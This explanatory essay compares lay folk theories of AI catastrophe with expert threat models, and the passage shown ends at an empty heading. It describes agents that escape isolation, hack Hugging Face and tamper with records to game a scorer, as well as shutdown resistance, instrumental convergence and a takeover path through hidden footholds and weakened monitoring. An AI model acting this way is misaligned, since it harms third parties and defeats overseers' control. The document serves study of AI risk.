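# Folk theories of AI danger and expert threat models

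## What folk theories and threat models are, and how to compare them

People have long disagreed about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could gravely harm humanity, or end it. Many of them do not build or study AI systems for a living, and they set out their views in books, blog posts, forum comments, letters to government and op-eds, often explaining how the harm would come about. Social scientists call this sort of informal explanation a folk theory. AI researchers put their own explanations in the form of a threat model, which states the steps by which AI could cause serious harm, along with the actors, conditions and outcome.

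Folk theories and expert threat models share a few terms. An AI model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is a fixed set of numerical weights that takes in text and returns probabilities for the next piece of text. An AI agent is a model combined with software that treats the model's output as actions, such as database queries, and feeds the results back in. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the same model can support very different systems depending on the software around it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a dictatorship that never ends.

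### Folk theories and the thermostat

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, explained the term "folk theory." It is "folk" because a social group shares it and its members learn it from everyday experience or from one another, whereas specialists learn their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments. It is a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, yield predictions and guide what people do. The belief that companies will skimp on safety because safety costs money counts as a theory, unlike mere unease about robots, because it explains past accidents, predicts more of them, and gives people who hold it a reason to want regulation.

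Kempton chose to study the household thermostat because nobody has to learn about it at school, yet many people adjust one more than once a day and so must be acting on some idea of how it works. He interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then held eight longer interviews with 12 people that focused on comfort and the thermostat. He also had automatic hourly records of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

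Kempton inferred two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. Heating engineers consider this simplified but essentially right. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, explained the valve theory most clearly. He compared the dial to a gas pedal, where pushing harder sends in more fuel and makes the car go faster. When he felt cold, he might turn the dial up high and then down again, unless a feeling he called Calvinist or Puritan held him back. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but his evidence was thin for a national figure: his own interviews, a Welsh study of 38 houses, and an unpublished study of 43 students in Massachusetts.

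The valve theory is wrong about how the furnace works, since the furnace runs at one speed and a higher setting only keeps it running longer. Yet people who believe the theory often do the sensible thing. They turn the heat up in cold weather, which helps in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms chilly, though it seems pointless on the feedback theory. They set the dial high on entering a cold house, and probably feel comfortable sooner, since walls and clothing warm up more slowly than the air. They also expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, and it does. One informant's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, thought that reheating the house would use more fuel than leaving the heat on. His theory of the device was better, but he reached the wrong conclusion because he lacked a theory of how warm houses lose heat. Kempton based these arguments on the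 physics of houses and did not measure anyone's comfort or fuel bill.

The theory's drawbacks are that people who hold it fiddle with the dial and may forget to turn it back down. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody changed the setting almost every waking hour, as a person would when trying to balance the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. Kempton had not interviewed that family, however, and conceded that a domestic quarrel over temperature could produce the same record. The theory is also hard to dislodge. Bill worked out a partial feedback theory under questioning, but seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten it. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study, also found distinct and inaccurate beliefs about heating, but some of them did not fit either of Kempton's two categories.

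Anyone with a thermostat finds out within hours whether the room is warm. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of folk theories among drivers of partly self-driving cars, describes a similar process at higher stakes. Drivers revise their theories as they meet odd situations on the road and as software updates change what the car does. Nobody can revise a theory of human extinction in this way, so a mistaken theory of AI catastrophe lacks the record of everyday usefulness that the valve theory of thermostats has.

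Folk theories can be correct. The Michigan farmer who told Kempton that the furnace would "kick on and off" to hold its temperature had a roughly correct one. Lin finds some truth in each of six popular misconceptions about language models. For instance, people who call these models "just autocomplete" are right that developers train them to predict the next piece of text, but wrong to treat that as a full account of a finished product with tools and memory.

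Lin also insists that "folk" describes a way of explaining, not the speaker's level of sophistication. Arie Rip (2006), in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, found several folk theories among scientists, including one about the public. They believed that public reaction to new technologies passes from "wow" to "yuck" as early enthusiasm turns into backlash. Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a blog post on Rip's paper, notes that such beliefs shape what people see and do, though nobody checks them systematically as they might a scientific theory.

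### Threat models and their parts

*Threat Models (AI)*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, defines a threat model as "a story of how a particular risk" plays out. Many folk theories would meet that definition, but researchers usually ask for more. In the slides for *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, asks for two models of the same system. A development model explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe. Shah added that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either, so the expert standard was, at least then, partly an aspiration.

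*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) compares threat modelling to risk modelling at NASA, where engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without trying to prove that any of them will happen. A threat model can also be conditional. Bales assumes, without arguing for it, that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI agent with insatiable goals. He then asks whether catastrophe could still occur. Neither his paper nor a lay writer's "imagine that" should be read as a forecast.

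The most explicit format comes from risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sort scenarios by actor, target and vector (the means of attack), break each one into steps, and put numbers on them. For cyberattacks the calculation amounts to

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

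In an invented example, ten groups each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 5 × 0.02 × $100 million, or $100 million a year. Murray and colleagues use ranges and simulations in place of single numbers, and they estimate the result with and without AI to see what AI adds. Laying out the steps of an attack is useful even without numbers, because it can show where attackers get stuck. If AI gets them past that step, a safeguard belongs there. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. This matters for any comparison with lay writing, because a slow loss of human influence would not count as a threat model under a format made for attacks.

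Folk theories and threat models can both be described with six parts: actor, motive or goal, capability, steps, outcome and remedy. The table below does this for two examples. One is an expert scenario that Bales discusses, with a remedy of the kind Murray and colleagues recommend. The other is a made-up lay sentence: "The billionaires will automate everything and then they won't need us."

| Part | Question | Expert scenario: a biological weapon | Invented lay sentence |
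|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what does the harm? | A terrorist group | Billionaires |
| Motive or goal | What is the actor after? | Mass killing | Unstated; presumably profit |
| Capability | What must AI be able to do? | Advise people who could not otherwise build the weapon | Do everyone's work |
| Steps | What happens, in what order? | The group gets advice, makes the weapon, releases it | Automation, then a gap |
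| Outcome | Who ends up worse off, and how badly? | An epidemic, of uncertain size | People are "not needed": poor, powerless or dead |
| Remedy | What would stop it? | Keep AI from helping with the step the group cannot manage alone | None given |

The second row has two names because people have motives, while researchers more often speak of an AI system's goals. The row also separates misuse, which is harm that people cause on purpose with AI, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An empty cell is not in itself an error. A one-line comment has no room for steps, and its writer may be able to supply them if asked. A book does have room, so leaving them out is a more serious omission.

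### What is missing, what is wrong, and what only lay people mention

Risk researchers developed a procedure for this kind of comparison decades ago, for hazards such as radon and HIV. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues call it the mental-models approach in *Risk Communication*. The researcher first draws the experts' understanding as an influence diagram, in which an arrow connects two factors if knowing one should change a prediction about the other. The researcher then conducts open-ended interviews with lay people, and finally uses questionnaires to measure how common the beliefs from the interviews are.

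The interviewer has to start with a broad question. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews from the early 1990s that opened with little more than "tell us about climate change". People brought up the ozone hole and spray cans and rarely mentioned energy use. A direct question about energy would have suggested the idea to them and hidden their confusion. Two coders then independently check each transcript against the experts' diagram and add codes for anything the diagram lacks. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to identify the most common beliefs, but not to estimate how common they are.

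The coding marks three kinds of difference between the lay account and the expert model. The lay account may leave something out, as when people interviewed about childhood vaccines described how vaccination protects the vaccinated child but not how a mostly vaccinated community protects everyone else. It may get something wrong, as with the spray cans. Or it may include a point that the expert model lacks. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023) describe a case from Kenya in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*. Food-safety experts there favoured a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses and did not know that shoppers were avoiding dipped birds for fear of the chemical. Here the gap was in the experts' model, and the method calls for them to fill it.

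Ho and Goh (2025), in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, applied this approach to AI in self-driving cars, comparing developers with the Singaporean public. Writing about AI catastrophe is harder to study this way. A researcher reading a blog post can't ask the writer to say more, so a missing step may be one that the writer knew and left out. The approach also requires a diagram of expert views to check lay views against, and for AI catastrophe that diagram would have to contain several rival accounts. Researchers can fairly mark a lay claim as wrong where it contradicts something known about how AI systems work. Where experts disagree, researchers can only record which of them the lay writer sides with, if any.

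### Dread, values and the "ignorant public"

Lay people and experts can also agree on how a hazard works and still rate it differently. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) traced lay ratings largely to two clusters of qualities. The first, which he called dread, covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and catastrophic, and whose risks may not fall on the people who benefit. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' ratings stayed closer to expected yearly deaths. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* reports that in a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems,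 while public polls from about the same time put chemical waste and water pollution first. An AI that ends humanity would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, whatever its probability.

Kara Morgan and Fischhoff criticise the "deficit model", which attributes such gaps between the public and experts to the public's lack of knowledge and biased judgment. If it were right, information should close the gaps. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* reports an experiment that tested a version of this idea, the "familiarity hypothesis" that people warm to nanotechnology as they learn about it. Participants given balanced information did not warm to it, and their cultural values shaped how they reacted.

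For AI the evidence is mixed. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews one study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and others in which technical competence was associated with greater trust. So knowledge seems to matter, but it does not reliably move people towards the experts' view, and some of the gap would probably remain however much people were taught.

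Of the six parts, capability and steps are claims about the world, and a writer can get them wrong. Outcome and remedy also involve judgments about what is worth protecting and who ought to decide. Two people may both expect AI to take over most office work but disagree about whether that is a harm, and better information about AI will not settle their disagreement.

### Who is lay and who is expert

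A lay writer is someone who writes about AI danger without training or professional work in AI, AI safety or AI policy. An expert has that training or does that work. Studies define experts differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people, accepted either graduate-level coursework in machine learning or one year of professional experience with it as sufficient. Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The 2025 survey's definition requires knowledge of machine learning but not of how AI might go wrong, so an engineer who tunes shopping recommendations could count as an expert without having read a paper on AI safety.

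Some people are hard to classify as expert or lay. A journalist who reports a researcher's threat model is passing on an expert account, but the journalist's own explanation of why AI will ruin us is a lay one, even if it draws on many interviews. Engineers in other fields are lay, though their vocabulary can make them sound like experts. The head of an AI company counts as an expert by profession, despite having an obvious commercial interest in what people believe about the product. The head of a supermarket chain that buys AI tools does not. A philosopher who works on AI risk, as Bales does, is an expert even without having built an AI system.

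Expertise in AI risk doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, cautions that its respondents are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues.

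## What experts think could go wrong, and how far they disagree

Researchers who worry about AI describe several ways it could do serious harm, most of which fit one of five threat models. The table shows these models with the six parts introduced earlier. The models overlap, and one catastrophe could involve several. For example, a race between companies might lead one company to release a misaligned system.

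| Threat model | Actor | Goal | Capability | Steps | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminals, terrorists, hostile states | Money, damage, killing | Expert help with dangerous work | Someone gets help from AI, prepares an attack, carries it out | Anything from fraud to an epidemic | Safeguards on models, better defences |
| Misalignment and loss of control | An AI system | One its developers did not intend | Planning, evading oversight | Training produces the wrong goal, people give the system access, it resists correction | Humans cannot stop it; at worst, extinction | Better training, monitoring, limits on access |
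| Competition | AI companies, governments | To be first | Enough value to make being first matter | Rivals speed up, each cuts safety work, one releases an unsafe system | Any of the other harms, made likelier | Shared rules, agreements to slow down |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Ordinary profit and convenience | Most human work, done more cheaply | AI replaces workers, then decision-makers, until institutions no longer need people | Humans lose their influence for good | Keeping people in positions that matter |
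| Concentration of power | A leader or small group | To seize or keep power | The work of soldiers, officials and staff | The group gains control of AI, then no longer needs other people's cooperation | Lasting dictatorship | Checks on who controls AI |

### Misuse

In this model, a person who wants to do harm uses AI to make up for a skill they lack. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could make biological and chemical weapons more dangerous. AI could help skilled people design deadlier agents, and it could give expert knowledge to people who lack it, so that more people could try. In one demonstration, researchers used an AI system built to find medicines to propose thousands of potentially toxic molecules. A list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon, which somebody has to make and deliver.

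*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, which is weaker evidence than showing that they would. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to conduct them. Smaller-scale misuse is therefore well documented, but a mass-casualty attack aided by AI remains a projection.

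### Misalignment and loss of control

Researchers usually use "goal" to mean an outcome that an AI system's actions reliably push towards, as a chess program's moves push towards checkmate. A system can have a goal in this sense without being conscious or wishing anyone harm.

Developers give a large language model its goals indirectly, by adjusting its weights until its outputs score well on some measure. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the measure is an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, the measure is fine but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same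 place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Throughout training, going to that spot had earned the same score as getting the coin, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which of the two the agent had learned to do.

Even an unintended goal that is harmless in itself could make an AI system dangerous, according to an argument that Swoboda and colleagues trace to Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system that someone has switched off cannot achieve any goal, and more money or computing power would help with nearly all of them. Self-preservation and resources are therefore useful for very different goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

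A toy calculation shows why the claim about "nearly any goal" is plausible. Suppose a system could bring about any of ten outcomes, and shutdown leads to only one of them. If the system's goal ranks the ten at random, shutdown ranks first one time in ten, and in the other nine cases the system does better by staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result of this kind for a broad class of simplified environments.

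The calculation assumes that goals are random and that the system plans perfectly. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. So the argument gives them a reason to expect resistance unless they succeed in training it away, but it doesn't prove that every advanced system will resist. There is some laboratory evidence of resistance. Rudaw, a news outlet, reports that a United Nations scientific panel found that AI systems in controlled settings had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

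In the classic version of the model, the system then improves its own abilities until it far exceeds human intelligence. By the time people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it can anticipate and defeat their attempts. Experts disagree a great deal about that leap in ability. A milder loss of control might not require it, because much depends on where people deploy the system. Bengio and colleagues list three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Limiting access is one of the simpler remedies, though it makes the product less useful.

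### Competition between developers

Bengio and colleagues point out that companies may skimp on such limits if they are expensive or slow to develop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

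Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. The most safety that the leading team can afford is then

safety = lead over the runner-up ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 0 if a team would be just as happy for its rival to win safely, and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can afford safety of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. Halving the enmity doubles the affordable safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

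No team in this model wants a disaster, and the race doesn't depend on greed. Two charities that distrusted each other would behave the same way, although lay writers often blame such races on greed. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. But their model assumes that the winner takes everything and that safety work only slows a team down. A company whose customers will pay for reliability is under less pressure to cut safety work.

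In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solutions, but say "they are locked in a race" to make AI more powerful (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). A company has an interest in saying that its rivals force it to move fast, so these statements are weaker evidence than a record of safety work it dropped.

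### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe without an AI takeover. They argue that states and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, that need weakens. Political scientists have long argued, similarly, that rulers of oil states can ignore their citizens more easily because they do not depend on taxing them.

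A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have. Governments come to rely on revenue from AI businesses and on AI advice. People then have less money and leverage to resist the next step. This could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. Lay stories about machines that make humans unnecessary often resemble this threat model, though they tend to leave out the intermediate steps.

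Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would see the change coming and pass laws against it while they still could, because a country or company that held back would fall behind the others, and because AI would also shape the culture and politics through which people might object. On the first step, Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence in early 2026. Studies of the United States and Denmark had detected no effect of AI on overall employment, while several others found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Job losses alone would not confirm the model, which also requires that people lose political influence and cannot win it back.

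### Concentration of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that every dictatorship needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but a leader whose AI systems do their work no longer has to persuade them. They consider three ways this could happen: a head of state could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him, a developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then adopt, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

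In this threat model, the AI follows the instructions of someone trying to seize power. Better alignment could make the danger worse, because an obedient system is more useful to a usurper than an unreliable one. The remedies are therefore mostly political and legal, such as independent audits for hidden loyalties and rules requiring military AI to follow the law. Of the five threat models, this one is closest to the greed story, in which people cause harm by using AI for profit or power.

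### How far experts disagree

AI risk researchers disagree about which of these scenarios is most likely. In *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it had probably happened, and 75 replied. The options included takeover by a superintelligence, a slower takeover by many systems, war and misuse. No scenario stood out, and "some other scenario" had the highest median probability, at 20%. These results predate ChatGPT, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they suggest that specialists at the time did not think their published threat models covered everything.

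*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts, covered a wider group. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Only about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

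Field found that opinions formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, respondents tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, they tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Across both clusters, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% agreed that these drives will emerge.

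Most respondents (78%) said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though even someone only mildly worried could agree with that. In the same survey, 43% said people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents apparently agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that somebody should work on a problem and that it gets too much attention.

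About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's experiment offers little support for the idea that reading changes minds, because respondents' views barely changed after they read a short text, in most cases one warning about AI or other technologies.

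Experts can also sound like lay people when a survey lets them use their own words. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another said people look to rogue AI as the cause and miss the slow harms that accumulate across society.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the arguments of optimists and pessimists about existential risk to find where they diverge. It uses language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers. On average, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable,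 but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether society could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as "design versus emergence," meaning whether AI is an artifact whose makers can anticipate what it will do or a process that develops in ways they can't foresee. This is close to the division Field found with a questionnaire. One podcast's guests are not a fair sample of experts, and a language model can misread an argument, though human coders checked the extracted reasoning for 30 speakers. If the finding holds, new evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute.

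Experts currently disagree widely about the probability of existential catastrophe. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. Larger surveys give figures in between. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so these numbers are better read as a rough measure of worry than as calculated risks.

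### "Normal technology" and other objections

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the most detailed alternative to these threat models in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work to use a new tool. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where mistakes could do serious harm, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will have time to develop controls and that much future work will consist of supervising AI. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would rather make society resilient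 to many kinds of shock than try to restrict the technology to a few organisations.

Critics can point to how quickly people have adopted AI so far. Bengio and colleagues report that 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024, and 46% did about half a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that asking a chatbot for help with an email is not the same as rebuilding a business around AI. I think critics would have a better reply if they pointed to AI companies, which adopt their own systems long before hospitals or banks do. If something goes wrong at an AI company first, slow adoption elsewhere gives less protection.

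Swoboda and colleagues examine three more objections that are popular in the press. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased systems, misinformation and loss of privacy, and benefits technology companies by keeping regulators focused on the future. They reply that interest in present harms has held steady or grown alongside the talk of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This reply isn't quite conclusive, because attention to present harms might otherwise have grown faster. But the objection is about priorities, so all five threat models could be sound even if it were right.

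Another objection is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, selfishness and gullibility, so society should work on those rather than on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that researchers who each act sensibly could still produce something dangerous together. If that also counts as a human failing, then so does every technological accident, and the advice to reduce human failings becomes too broad to act on.

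The last objection is that humanity would have many chances to stop. People would have to build the dangerous system, supply it with resources, connect it to weapons and then fail to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances aren't real, since a superintelligence could persuade people, break into computers and hide copies of itself. That reply depends on how superintelligence is defined, and it doesn't answer someone who doubts that such a system is coming. Their point about the earliest chance, deciding not to build the system, is easier to check. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation where one of the paper's authors works, called for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading company joined.

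### A test case: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were taking a hacking test, and many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

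The misalignment model fits this well. OpenAI wanted honest solutions but the agents pursued passing scores, which is the gap that goal misspecification describes. They sought information and access to get those scores, and went ahead with the attack even though they recognised that it lay outside their tasks. Hostility to humans does not seem to have played a part. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they did try to tamper with records to fool the scorer.

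Self-preservation fits less well, since some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. This is consistent with instrumental convergence if the agents were in effect pursuing a shared goal, but not with the picture of a machine clinging to its own existence. The misuse model does not fit, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Gradual disempowerment and concentration of power do not apply to an event that lasted days and put nobody in power. Competition might have made OpenAI less careful, but the investigators did not examine the company's safeguards, so their findings cannot show whether it did.

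Whether this was a loss of control depends on how strictly one uses the term. The UN's scientific panel, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. Humans halted the incident, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control. It calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation", which Narayanan and Kapoor's view would also suggest. It is more concerned that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions. Both can be true, since better security would have contained the agents without changing their goals.

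Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went much further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with earlier cases of AI cheating, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the sequence she fears, agents establish a hidden foothold inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the company gives them more of its work, and governments come to depend on the results. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The percentage describes how large a jump the incident seemed to her, and the steps after the foothold remain hypothetical.

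The investigation is limited because OpenAI supplied the records and could redact the findings, and because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The agents were also working on a hacking test, a task already close to a break-in, so the case is weaker evidence about agents that handle invoices.

### Low risk now, high risk soon

Several prominent researchers gave stark warnings that autumn. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worried that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that they are learning to game the grading. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according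 to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He also considered current models low-risk.

Hubinger's two judgments are compatible if risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable enough to do great harm. METR's reviewers reached much the same conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review.

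In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to such research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. As that happens, a low-risk verdict based on limited capabilities has to be renewed often and becomes harder to support each time.

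## Lay writing that blames greed and the people in charge

In the autumn of 2026, as researchers' warnings reached the newspapers, essayists and bloggers without technical training were publishing their own explanations of the danger. Several told a greed story, in which harm comes from people who build or use AI for profit or power. *The Swarm of Corporate Executives Is the AI Threat* (2026), an op-ed on the American news site Common Dreams, states this theory in its title. The greed story differs from the expert models of competition, misuse and concentrated power mainly in its explanation of why people are dangerous. It can look like a plain-language version of those models because they also involve people doing dangerous things with AI.

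### What a few texts can show

Close reading of an essay can show how its writer gets from greed to catastrophe, and where a step is missing, but not how common the explanation is. Most of the texts below were chosen because their titles blame the powerful, so finding greed in them is not evidence about lay writing in general. In a letter to Newsday's *Musings* (2026), a reader takes the existential threat just as seriously but treats AI companies as part of the remedy. The reader asks them and scientists to organise a meeting like the 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists worked on voluntary safety rules for genetic research.

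The available book counts don't show how many books blame AI danger on greed or the people in charge. Research on self-publishing has mostly dealt with volume, sales and AI-written text, and none of the studies below sorts books on AI danger by what they argue. Publishers Weekly (2026) reported that about 3.5 million self-published titles appeared in the United States in 2025, up 38.7% in a year. That figure counts ISBNs, the identification numbers on books, so it counts a paperback and an e-book of the same work twice and misses e-books without an ISBN. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new e-books on Amazon instead and found that monthly releases had roughly tripled since 2022, to more than 300,000. Amazon said its own data did not show that much growth but would not share the figures, according to FlowingData (2026).

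AI wrote part of many of these books. Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 titles through detection software, and the share containing AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to over 60% during 2025. The fastest-growing categories were mostly non-fiction and included computers and technology, which might well include books on AI danger. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the full text of 14,419 self-published genre fiction books. The software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in 20% of them. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

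*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 13 of the 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI, a far higher share than for any other subject. Some had concrete evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing.

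AI-written text could make lay theories look closer to expert ones than they are. Developers train language models on the experts' arguments, so a writer with only a hunch about greedy companies could ask a chatbot for a chapter on it and get back an account of instrumental convergence. Outsiders can't tell how much AI help any of the writers below had, so their texts are better evidence of which explanations are circulating than of what each writer believes.

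### How greed leads to catastrophe

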